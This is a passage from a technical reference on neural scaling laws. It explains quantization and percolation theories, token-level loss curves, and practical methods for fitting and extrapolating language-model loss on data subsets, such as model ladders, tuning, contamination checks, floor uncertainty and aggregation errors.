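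"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" trained networks on a set of 500 puzzles, varying the width from 10 to 500 neurons, the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples, and the training time up to 200,000 steps. In all three cases, the loss on a single puzzle stayed at the level of guessing up to some scale and then dropped to almost zero. Because the drops came at different scales, the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The results for width were noisier, possibly because a small network's random starting parameters influence which puzzles it learns.

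The mechanism worked, but the exponents didn't match the theory. For training steps, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.29, and the measured one was 0.45. Part of the gap is because the network learned rare puzzles faster than the theory assumes. Using the measured relation between frequency and learning time raises the prediction to 0.35. Much of the rest probably comes from having only 500 puzzles. The derivation sums over an infinite list of quanta, but here the loss reaches zero once the network has learned the last puzzle. Once it has learned 100 puzzles, the remaining loss is about half of what an infinite list would give.

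The same should be true of any narrow subset of text. It draws on a limited number of quanta, so its loss can fall faster than a power law and then stop falling quite abruptly.

### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia language models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on individual tokens. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model didn't fit the trend. The token losses covered a continuous range, unlike losses in the puzzle task, which are near either the guessing level or zero. Losses near zero were the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats.

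The loss on some tokens dropped once, at a particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues called these tokens polygenic, a term from genetics for traits that depend on many genes, and suggested that several quanta each lower the loss on such a token a little.

This explanation makes the theory hard to test, because the theory can account for a sharp curve with one quantum and a smooth curve with many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged the problem. They said that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. They also allowed that a larger model might learn different things from a smaller one, instead of learning the same quanta and adding more.

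The predicted relation between exponents is easier to check. An exponent of 0.083 for model size implies 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06 on Pythia. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for model size implies 0.071 for data, but they found a higher value, 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for steps, and proposes a "Domino" model in which the two are equal.

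The floor complicates these comparisons because the theory describes the loss above the floor, whereas Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss. If the true curve has exponent a and the floor makes up half of the loss, a fit without a floor gives an exponent of about a/2. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged the data too messy to confirm or contradict their theory. A forecaster should therefore measure both the data exponent and the parameter exponent rather than calculate the first from the second.

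*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also criticises the theory for treating quanta as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence, from language-model checkpoints, that models do learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

Michaud and colleagues also treated parameters and data as separate limits, although in practice larger models learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead uses a law in which parameters and unique data together limit the number of quanta, so the gain from a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quanta theory to argue that a more expressive architecture should scale better. Both papers apply the theory, but neither shows that language models learn in quanta.

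### Sigmoids and the spectrum of learning times

The largest test at the level of tokens is by Wang and colleagues, who ran more than 110 training runs. They fitted the loss on each validation token with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

loss(x) = after + Δ [1 − σ(λ(x − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z))

"After" is the loss on the lower plateau, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ is the learning time. Suppose a token's loss falls from 3 nats to 1, with x in thousands of steps, τ = 40 and λ = 0.5. The loss is 2 nats at step 40,000, and the middle 80% of the drop takes 4.4/λ, or about 8,800 steps. The loss hardly changes outside that window.

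The slope of this curve, with the sign reversed, is the rate at which the model is learning the token. This rate forms a single hump centred on τ. Wang and colleagues call the hump the learning pulse, and the area under it equals Δ. They grouped the pulses by learning time, aligned them at their centres, and averaged them within each group. The average pulses had nearly the same shape in every group, so tokens learned late differed from those learned early mainly in when the drop came.

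The distribution of learning times across tokens, or learning-time spectrum, then largely determines the average curve. Placing a copy of the average pulse at each token's learning time and adding up the copies reconstructs the rate at which the average loss falls. The spectrum was approximately a power law. If the number of tokens with learning time τ is proportional to τ^(-(a+1)), the number still to be learned at scale x is proportional to x^(-a), and so is the loss above the floor. With a = 0.25, half of the tokens still unlearned at 1 billion training tokens remain unlearned at 16 billion.

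Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis along three axes:

| Axis | Runs | Models | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One main run, two repeats | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion |

The reconstruction matched the measured rate closely on all three, although the largest models and the longest training came from different experiments. It also explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate for a 19-million-parameter model with other tokenizers and data mixes.

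The match is weaker evidence for the sigmoid than it may seem from these figures, because any flexible curve that fits each token reasonably well will produce roughly the right average. The common pulse is also an average, and the drops for individual tokens varied in size and sharpness.

Their experiment with synthetic data gives better evidence that the spread of learning times determines the shape of the average curve, because they controlled the spread. They trained a model on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, where longer expressions take more operations to solve. When all lengths were equally common, the model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last, and the average loss fell almost linearly rather than as a power law.

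Wang and colleagues also differ from Michaud and colleagues on how skills combine. In the polygenic account of Michaud and colleagues, each quantum a token depends on lowers the token's loss a little, so the curve descends in several steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy only after the model has learned every regularity needed to predict it, so its loss drops once, when the model learns the last of them. The digits of a long sum might work like this, since a model that can add digits but can't carry will still get many of them wrong.

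### Noisy curves and power laws

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reached a different conclusion about single tokens. The study pretrained OLMo-2, an open language model, with several token budgets and recorded the loss on each validation token across checkpoints. The curves varied, were often noisy and had no obvious common form. The best-fitting power law for a token usually decreased with scale, and it fit well for a substantial fraction of tokens.

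Both studies found that the losses on individual tokens follow very different paths, and that the smooth power law appears only when they are averaged. In the OLMo-2 study, the error of the power-law fit fell rapidly as more tokens were included in the average. Neither study supports the idea that every token's loss follows its own power law.

Several things could explain the disagreement over shape. Whichever form is fitted to noisy data, a number of the fits tend to look reasonable. Many tokens are learned early, so a study may record only the last part of their drop, which a power law can imitate. The curve of a polygenic token with many small steps also looks smooth. The examples Wang and colleagues chose to display look cleaner than a random sample would.

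A direct comparison would fit both forms to the same tokens' losses at early checkpoints, then score their predictions at later ones. Other researchers could do this with the loss curves of 1 million tokens that Wang and colleagues have published. This would be a more useful test for forecasting than comparing their fits to a completed run, because a sigmoid has four adjustable numbers and can follow a finished curve closely.

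The earlier *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) also found that the curves of single tokens were too irregular for a sigmoid. Chang and Bergen had previously fitted sigmoids to a word's loss averaged over all its occurrences. The curves for a word in a single sentence had peaks and dips, so the 2024 study used a flexible curve made of 25 segments instead. This suggests that a sigmoid may describe a group of similar tokens better than it describes most tokens in the group.

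### Brill's percolation theory

Michaud and colleagues assumed that the frequencies of quanta follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tried to derive this from the structure of the data. In Brill's model, every possible input is a point on a grid, and two neighbours are linked if the same rule gives the right answer for both. The linked inputs form clusters, and each cluster needs its own rule. Brill assumed that the links are random, since a general-purpose learner's input format has no particular relation to the structure of the outside world. Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, describes the resulting clusters.

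The curve's shape depends on how likely a link is. Well above a critical probability, one giant cluster dominates the data, so the model approximates a single function more and more finely and the loss falls as a smooth power law. At the critical probability there are clusters of all sizes. On a grid with six or more dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to 1/k², which is the frequency law of the quantization model with α = 1. The same theory therefore predicts either quanta or smooth learning, depending on the data.

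In Brill's theory, a model also learns each cluster gradually. The best strategy is to allocate capacity to the largest cluster first and start on smaller ones as returns diminish. The loss on a small cluster is flat until the model begins to allocate capacity to it, and then falls as a power law. The curve resembles a sigmoid at the start but has a long tail of further improvement. If a cluster's rule is easy to fit, the loss falls steeply enough to look like a sudden drop.

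The theory's predicted exponents don't match those of language models yet. When the clusters are easy to fit, α = 1 gives an exponent of 1 for model size and 0.5 for data, but measured exponents are often around 0.1. The comparison for model size isn't exact, because Brill measures size in effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how to convert these into parameters. He tested the theory on simulated data, not text. Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, also uses percolation to explain emergence, but applies it to the algorithms a network can adopt.

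Wang and colleagues offer a more linguistic explanation for the power law. Language is built in levels, from common short patterns to rare complex ones. If each level has four times as many patterns as the one below, and each pattern is eight times rarer, then the number of patterns with frequency f is proportional to f^(-2/3). This is a power law because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the level while their frequency shrinks exponentially.

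Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic features of the models, rather than the data, determine the exponents. For example, they argue that the softmax function, which turns a model's outputs into probabilities, makes the excess loss fall in proportion to training time to the power −1/3. If they're right, the exponents would be the same for a wide range of data, and subsets would differ mainly in the amplitude A and the floor E. Forecasting would then be easier, with only two numbers to fit for each subset. The nearly parallel curves that Kaplan and colleagues found for whole domains are consistent with this, but narrow subsets may behave differently.

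### Tokens whose loss rises

All these shapes fall or stay flat, but the loss on some tokens goes up. Chang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different starting parameters and data orders, and tracked the loss on 1 million unseen tokens at 222 checkpoints. Many tokens had sudden rises as well as sudden drops, often at similar points in all five runs. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The rises are therefore not just random noise, and training again with a new seed won't remove them.

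Chang and colleagues measured forgetting as the total amount by which a token's smoothed curve rises during training. Forgetting was lower for common tokens and for tokens that the previous four words make likely. Together these two features explained about 23% of the variation in forgetting. Among 269 tokens with a very low final loss but a high forgetting score, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits (1.7 nats) that the model later reversed.

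Part of the explanation is that a model learns in stages. Its predictions first resemble the overall frequencies of words, then those of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. A token can have a low loss early in training because it's a common word, and a higher loss once the model uses the context. Chang and colleagues found 122 tokens that seemed to be learned very early although the preceding words made them unlikely. For 89% of them, the loss reached its minimum in the first 1,000 steps and later rose substantially.

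A model's loss on some text can rise even as the model improves. If a writer ends the sentence "The capital of France is" with "beautiful", a model that learns to expect "Paris" will have a higher loss on that token but be a better model overall. Averages over many sentences mostly hide such cases, but a subset chosen for its unusual wording could contain many of them. Its loss curve might then rise, much as accuracy fell on the non-monotone photographs of Kaplun and colleagues.

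### What the shape implies for a forecast

The spread of learning times within a subset determines how well its later curve can be predicted from its early one. The three invented subsets below each start at a loss of 3 nats and have a floor of 1 nat.

| Loss in nats at | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion | 256 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning times widely spread | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
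| All learning times between 64 and 256 billion | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Half early, half late | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A forecaster with models trained on up to 64 billion tokens can predict the last value for the first subset by fitting a power law with a floor. For the second, the same data show no drop, and the natural forecast is 2 nats too high. The third is the most misleading because its loss has fallen and levelled off, so a fit would put the floor at 2 nats. A floor estimated from a plateau is reliable only if the model has nothing left to learn about the subset, and we can't tell that from the loss alone.

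Even a large subset gives little warning when its learning times are close together. Suppose its loss drops by 0.8 nats, close to the median that Wang and colleagues measured, and a change must exceed the 0.02 nats of variation between runs to be trusted. On a sigmoid, the loss doesn't fall by 0.02 nats until 3.7/λ before the midpoint, which is less than the 4.4/λ that the middle 80% of the drop takes. If the learning times vary somewhat, the earliest tokens provide more warning. A model may also be changing internally while its loss is flat. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that useful internal features built up gradually before the loss on a task suddenly fell.

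For a broad subset such as a domain, a power law with a floor is a reasonable default. To get predictions for their experiments on reweighting the training data, Wang and colleagues similarly fitted power laws, not sigmoids, to the loss on whole training samples, each of which contains many tokens. For a narrow skill, the forecaster should also fit a sigmoid and compare the two projections. If the small models' losses are still on the upper plateau, a flat line and a sigmoid with almost any later learning time will fit them equally well.

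## Measuring, fitting and extending the curves

To measure subset curves, a forecaster trains a series of models that differ only in scale, tunes each one and scores them all on the same held-out subsets. The forecaster also repeats some runs with new random seeds. The first fit leaves out the largest models, and the forecaster tests it on them. The forecaster then fits the curves again using all the models and extends them to the scale of the future model.

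### Training the ladder

The models in a ladder should share an architecture, a tokenizer, a data mix and a training schedule. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of seven sizes, from about 4 million to 268 million parameters, each roughly double the last, on 32 tokens of web text per parameter. When tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with 1 billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million, so the smaller models need little enough compute for many experiments.

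Keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters constant also simplifies the fit, because a single scale then describes the whole ladder. The exponent still depends on which scale the forecaster plots. On this ladder, an exponent of 0.2 for model size corresponds to 0.1 for compute.

If the future model will have a different ratio, the formula needs two scales. The usual choice is the Chinchilla law, named after a DeepMind model of 2022:

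L(N, D) = E + A N^(-a) + B D^(-b)

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula treats their effects as independent, so doubling the data lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that extra data helped larger models more in two large collections of runs. They raised the sum of the N and D terms to a power k before adding the floor. The Chinchilla law is the case k = 1, and the best fits to these runs had k between 0.31 and 0.45. On two other sets of measurements, including the original Chinchilla ones, k was 0.77 to 0.90, so the interaction between model size and data was weaker there.

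A change in the training recipe partway up the ladder can look like a change in what the models have learned. If the developer starts removing duplicate documents before training the upper rungs, for example, the losses on most subsets will shift at the same rung. A newly learned skill affects only the subsets that depend on it, so a kink at the same rung in nearly every curve is more likely to come from the recipe.

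The rungs should also be far apart. With four rungs, each double the one before, and a random error of 3% in the excess loss at each, the uncertainty in the exponent is about 0.02 even if the forecaster knows the floor. Making each rung four times the one before would halve that uncertainty, but the top rung would be 8 times larger and cost 64 times as much.

### Tuning every rung

Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the number of examples in each update. Lourie and colleagues varied seven of them at random and tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes. They checked what the scaling curve would have looked like after a shorter search. With 4 combinations per size, no curve was visible. With 16, the results were still too erratic for a reliable estimate. With 64, the curve was clear but extrapolated poorly.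 The forecast was accurate only with 256.

Small models need a longer search because fewer hyperparameter combinations work well for them. The share of combinations with a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss. This number fell to about one as the models grew. By their calculation, which ignores random variation between runs, a search that takes 100 runs with two effective hyperparameters would take about 14 with one and 858 with three.

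A search that is too short usually makes the forecast too optimistic. The small models' losses come out too high while the larger models' losses are about right, so the fitted curve falls too steeply. One way to check whether the search was too short is to double it at the smallest rung and see if the best loss drops noticeably.

Most other choices mattered less. Counting parameters in six different ways made little difference, but letting the learning rate decay before measuring the loss cut the squared forecast error at the largest size by 98%. To limit the compute this needed, Lourie and colleagues saved eight checkpoints during each run and continued training from each one for 25% more steps while the learning rate fell almost to zero. A single run therefore covered eight amounts of data. They dropped the two smallest, which fitted the curve badly.

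They tuned for the average loss, and it's unclear whether 256 combinations would also give smooth curves for small subsets. The forecaster should still choose one model per rung by its average loss and take every subset's loss from that model. Choosing a different model for each subset would favour lucky results, and the subset losses would no longer add up to the loss of any real model.

Picking the best of many runs biases its measured loss downward. If 256 combinations were equally good and their losses varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the lowest would be nearly 0.06 nats below the average. Retraining the chosen combination with new seeds removes this bias.

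### Scoring every model on the same text

All the rungs must be evaluated on the same held-out text, divided into the same subsets, and that text must not appear in the training data. Models can memorise passages, and larger models memorise more. Suppose that 2% of a subset's tokens come from documents in the training data, and that memorisation lowers the loss on them from 2 nats on the smallest rung to 0.2 on the largest. The subset's average loss then falls by 0.036 nats without any gain in skill. This makes the fitted curve too steep or its floor too low, so the forecast for new text is too optimistic.

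When held-out text overlaps with the training data, the larger rungs have losses near zero on some long passages and ordinary losses on similar ones. A forecaster can remove held-out documents that share an exact run of, say, 50 tokens with the training data, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Text written after the training data was collected is safer, and so is private text, such as the internal codebase that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss.

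A subset with too few tokens gives a noisy estimate of the loss, because the loss varies a lot from one token to the next. If the standard deviation is 2.5 nats, an average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.025 nats, and an average over 1 million has a standard error of 0.0025. Since every rung is evaluated on the same tokens, much of this error moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. But if only three passages in the subset need a certain skill, the curve will have a step where the models learn to handle those passages, and the curve for a larger sample of the same kind of text might not have that step.

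To check for this, the forecaster can split the subset into two halves and fit a curve to each. If the two forecasts differ by more than the forecaster can tolerate, the subset needs more text. The split should keep each document whole, since tokens from the same document tend to vary together.

### Repeating runs with new seeds

Some of the scatter around a curve comes from the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Hoiem and colleagues modelled this scatter for image classifiers. They trained several networks on different parts of the data at each size and assumed that the variance of the error was

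variance = σ₀² + σ²/n

where n is the number of training examples. The first term comes from the random start and the optimisation, and stays the same at every scale. The second comes from the choice of examples and shrinks as n grows. When fitting the curve, they gave noisier measurements less weight, and they gave each size the same total weight however many networks they had trained at it. They tested the fits by leaving out one size at a time and predicting its error from the others. For 16 classifiers, the average mistake was 1.04 percentage points with these weights and 1.21 without them.

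For language models, a forecaster can train several seeds on each of the smaller subsets but perhaps only one on the largest. The repeated runs show how much the loss varies at each subset size, which the forecaster can use to estimate the uncertainty of the single run. They also show whether a bump in the curve is real. The loss on some tokens rises at similar points in every run, so a bump that recurs with each seed belongs in the curve.

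Lourie and colleagues used the same seeds for all their runs and changed only the hyperparameters, so their results don't separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the hyperparameters.

### Fitting the curve and its floor

Fitting the curve means finding the values of the floor E, the amplitude A and the exponent a that bring it closest to the measurements. The floor is the least reliable part of the fit, because over a limited range a curve with a high floor and a fast approach to it can look almost the same as one with a low floor and a slow approach. The table compares the curve from the start of this reference, 1.5 + 2x^(-0.25), with 1 + 2.5x^(-0.184), which has the same loss at 1 billion and 16 billion tokens.

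| Training tokens | Loss with a floor of 1.5 | Loss with a floor of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 billion | 2.91 | 2.94 |
| 16 billion | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 256 billion | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 4,096 billion | 1.75 | 1.54 |

Between 1 and 16 billion tokens, the two curves differ by at most about 0.02 nats, which is within the usual variation between seeds. At 4,096 billion tokens, they differ by 0.21 nats. A forecaster whose largest run had 16 billion tokens could not tell which curve was right.

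This happens with real data too. When Videau and colleagues fitted the same 302 runs with two formulas, the Chinchilla law gave a loss floor of 0.45 nats and their own formula gave 0.03. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determined the total loss but not the floor. Videau and colleagues did not conclude from the lower estimate that the loss could fall almost to zero.

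The choice of floor can reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through each layer. With a separate floor for each version, the fitted curves crossed beyond the largest tested model, and post-norm came out ahead. With a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm partly because it led at the scales they had measured.

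A forecaster can deal with this by reporting a range of forecasts. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) gives a method for finding the lowest and highest predictions at the target scale among all sets of parameters that fit the measurements nearly as well as the best one. For the curves in the table, the range at 4,096 billion tokens would run at least from 1.54 to 1.75 nats. Its width depends on how much worse than the best fit a curve is allowed to be, and the noise between seeds is a sensible guide to that limit.

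Outside evidence can narrow the range of plausible loss floors. If a larger public model has a loss of 1.3 nats on the same text and hasn't trained on it, a floor of 1.5 nats is doubtful. The comparison has to allow for different tokenizers, and the public model may have trained on more text of that kind.

### Testing the fit on the largest rungs

A close fit to the measured points is weak evidence that a formula will forecast well. When Hoiem and colleagues added a fourth parameter to the power law with a floor, the fit improved slightly, with R², the share of the variation that a formula explains, rising from 0.998 to 0.999. But the average error of predictions at a training-set size left out of the fit rose from 1.04 to 1.30 points, because the extra parameter had fitted some of the noise.

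The held-out points need to be the largest rungs, not random ones, so that the test imitates the real forecast. Videau and colleagues tested both choices, and their results show how much the choice matters. The table gives their average errors, as a percentage of the loss, on their own collection of runs. All the fitted runs used models with fewer than 2.8 billion parameters.

| Formula | Random runs within the range | Larger models | More data | Larger models and more data |
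|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 0.81% | 0.83% | 1.44% | 5.17% |
| Skaling law | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.58% | 0.70% |

The Chinchilla law had an R² of 0.992 on the random runs, but its error was six times larger when both model size and data went beyond the fitted range. But the last column comes from only three runs. On the other collection, seven runs beyond the range gave errors of 2.46% and 2.31%, so the new formula had almost no advantage there. These errors are percentages of the total loss, so if the floor makes up half of the loss, a 1% error in the total is a 2% error in the excess.

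A simpler formula does well for a ladder with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters. Videau and colleagues grouped the runs by that ratio and fitted a power law with a floor to the lower-compute runs in each group. It predicted the eight highest-compute runs with an average error of 0.99%, compared with 2.34% for the Chinchilla law, fitted to the lower-compute runs from all the groups together, and 0.60% for their own formula.

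Tests on single domains are rarer. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits formulas for the loss on each domain to small models trained on few tokens, and reports good predictions for larger models trained on many more tokens. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) fits a domain's loss on models with fewer than 2.7 billion parameters and predicts it for models with 2.7 billion, with an R² close to 1. This R² is less informative than it looks because it depends on how much the test runs' losses differ. For this reason, Videau and colleagues didn't report R² for runs outside the fitted range.

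The held-out rungs can also help choose the formula. For models trained on images and captions, *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares formulas by their error on held-out larger runs and finds that one with a floor predicts better than one without. But choosing a formula by this error makes the error look too small, which may also have happened when Xu and colleagues chose their clustering algorithm this way. Lourie and colleagues avoided this problem by using three groups of rungs. They fitted the curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, made their choices using models of 67 and 134 million, and kept the models of 268 million for the final test, where the typical error was about 0.0045 bits per character.

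After the test, the forecaster fits the chosen formula again with all the rungs, including the largest, which is the most useful measurement because it is closest to the future model. The test error applies only to a jump of similar size. Lourie and colleagues tested an eightfold jump in model size, and their result doesn't establish that the same curve would hold for a thousandfold jump.

### How the error grows with distance

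The further a forecast is from the centre of the fitted scales on a logarithmic axis, the more a small error in the exponent affects it. For a ladder that runs from x = 1 to x = 100, the centre is x = 10. If the exponent is uncertain by 0.02, the excess loss at d times the centre is uncertain by a factor of d^0.02. At 100 times the centre, the forecast excess loss could therefore be off by about 9%, since 100^0.02 = 1.096 and 100^(-0.02) = 0.912. At 10,000 times the centre, it could be off by 17% to 20%.

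In the earlier example, 9% of an excess loss of 0.5 nats is 0.045 nats. That is small next to a total loss of 2 nats, but it is more than double the variation between seeds and could hide a new skill in a small subset. Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that an uncertain floor adds to this error, and that the two are linked because changing the floor also changes the fitted amplitude and exponent. Error bars that treat one of these numbers as known are too narrow. Hoiem and colleagues' 95% bounds, for example, take the exponent as given.

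Errors at some rungs matter more than at others. If the floor is known, fitting a power law means drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the excess loss, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values. Lourie and colleagues give the weight of rung j as

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / S

Here K is the number of rungs, u_j is the logarithm of the scale of rung j, ū is the mean of these logarithms, u* is the logarithm of the target scale, and S is the sum of (u_k − ū)² over all the rungs. The next table applies the formula to four rungs, each at twice the scale of the one before, and shows the percentage change in the forecast excess loss when the measured excess loss at one rung is 1% too high.

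| Target | Error at 4 million | At 8 million | At 17 million | At 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 million parameters | −1.1% | −0.2% | +0.7% | +1.6% |
| 34 billion parameters | −3.2% | −0.9% | +1.4% | +3.7% |

Errors at the two ends of the ladder affect the forecast most, and the direction of the effect reverses in the middle. If poor tuning leaves the smallest model's excess loss 5% too high, the forecast is about 5% too low at 268 million parameters and about 14% too low at 34 billion. Lourie and colleagues suggest searching hyperparameters more thoroughly at the ends than in the middle, but they haven't yet run an experiment planned this way.

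### When subsets have different exponents

Even a perfect fit to the aggregate curve can give a wrong forecast if the subsets improve at different rates. Suppose subset A holds 80% of the tokens and has an excess loss of x^(-0.30), while subset B holds 20% and has an excess loss of x^(-0.05). The table shows each subset's contribution to the aggregate excess loss, weighted by its share of the tokens. The single power law passes through the aggregate at x = 1 and x = 100, so its exponent is about 0.222.

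| Scale x | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | True sum | Single power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.201 | 0.159 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.177 | 0.129 |

The forecast of 0.129 at x = 10,000 is 27% too low because A and B improve at different rates. Halving the excess loss takes about 10 times the scale on A and about a million times the scale on B. At x = 1, A supplies four fifths of the excess loss, so the aggregate falls quickly. By x = 10,000, B supplies 71% of it, because B's excess loss has fallen much less than A's.

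The same thing happens with any number of decaying power laws. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of the aggregate at scale x is

s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …

where a_i is the exponent of subset i and s_i is its share of the excess loss remaining at that scale. The subsets with small exponents lose their excess loss more slowly, so their shares grow and the weighted average of the exponents falls. In the example it falls from 0.25 at x = 1 to 0.19 at x = 100 and 0.12 at x = 10,000. The rate at which it falls with the logarithm of x equals the variance of the exponents, weighted by the same shares. The aggregate is therefore a straight line only if all the exponents are equal. Otherwise it flattens, and a straight line through two of its points passes below it at every larger scale.

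Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, make the same point about a sum of two power laws, whose slope can only become shallower as scale grows. If a measured aggregate curve becomes steeper, some part of it isn't a decaying power law. The curves for several subsets may have started to drop suddenly, or the recipe may have changed.

Adding a floor to the single power law improves its predictions for a while. A fit through the true sums at x = 1, 10 and 100 gives a floor of 0.121 and an exponent of 0.28, and predicts 0.186 at x = 10,000, only 5% too high. But the true curve in this example has no floor. The fitted floor comes from the slow improvement on B, and by x = 100 million the fit predicts 0.126 where the true sum is 0.083. Finding this error requires the curve for B, because it can't be seen in the aggregate curve alone.

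Comparing the weighted sum of the subset curves with the aggregate, as described earlier, can catch such mistakes. A mismatch at a measured scale means the forecaster has counted tokens twice, left some out or used the wrong shares. At the target scale, the sum should usually be slightly above a straight-line projection of the aggregate.

In the example, the single power law fails this check. It predicts 0.129 in total, and the curve for B accounts for 0.126 of that, which leaves 0.003 for A. A's excess loss per token would then have to fall from 0.25 at x = 100 to about 0.004 at x = 10,000, but A's own curve predicts 0.063. At least one of the projections must be wrong.

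Checking that the subset projections add up to a plausible total misses some errors. Two projections can be wrong in opposite directions and offset each other, and the projection for a subset with 0.1% of the tokens can be wrong by 1 nat but change the total by only 0.001. The check works best for large subsets with slow curves, which dominate the aggregate at large scales.

### Separate fits, pooled fits and learned forecasters

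The simplest approach fits a separate curve to each subset, as Slice Tuner does. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) uses this approach as a baseline, fitting a floor, two amplitudes and two exponents for each benchmark. Separate fits allow for real differences between subsets, but five parameters are a lot to estimate from a few noisy measurements.

Caballero and colleagues propose a more flexible formula that can follow curves that bend more than once. It joins several power laws smoothly at breaks, where the slope changes, and includes terms for overfitting and badly chosen hyperparameters. They fitted it and several other formulas to results at smaller scales and compared the errors at larger ones. Theirs had the lowest error on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. Three of the other formulas could in principle follow the same shapes while assuming less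 about how they arise, but they forecast worse on most tasks, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

The formula still can't forecast a distant break. Caballero and colleagues tested it on a puzzle that a network fails for hundreds of training steps before its loss visibly improves. The forecast was accurate when some fitted points were near the break. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and still needed fitted points close to the break. If a subset is still on its upper plateau at the ladder's largest rung, repeating runs therefore helps much less than adding a larger rung.

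Pooling uses the other subsets to steady the fit for a small or noisy one. In a simple version, the forecaster averages the subset's own exponent with the typical exponent of similar subsets, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If a subset's own fit gives 0.05 with an uncertainty of 0.06, and similar subsets average 0.20 with a spread of 0.04, the pooled exponent is 0.15. If the subset had enough data to reduce its own uncertainty to 0.01, the pooled exponent would be 0.06, close to its own fit of 0.05.

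Pooling exponents is risky because a subset may really learn more slowly than the others. If the measurements for B in the earlier example had been noisy, pooling would have raised its exponent and made its forecast too low. Pooling would be safest if Liu and Gore are right that the exponent hardly depends on the data. A forecaster can test this by comparing the held-out errors of fits with shared and separate exponents.

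Some methods pool information across curves in other ways. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) fits one law jointly to the losses on all domains, with extra parameters that link pairs of domains, and refits it every 1,000 training steps as new losses come in. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a range around each prediction, and links curves that have something in common, such as translation curves for the same source language and model size.

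A third approach replaces the formula with a neural network. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called NeuNeu to predict the rest of a learning curve from its start. NeuNeu predicts accuracy on a benchmark task rather than loss. The researchers wanted something more flexible than a formula because benchmark scores take many shapes as models grow. In an earlier study, as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scaled reliably.

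Hu and colleagues' network takes two inputs. The first is the model's accuracies on the task so far, with the amount of compute between each pair of checkpoints. They used these gaps instead of total compute so that the network could apply what it had learned from small runs to large ones. The second is the probability that the latest checkpoint gives to each of 256,000 validation tokens. Convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, compress these probabilities, and a small transformer combines them with the accuracies. The network outputs five estimates of the accuracy at a chosen later point, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

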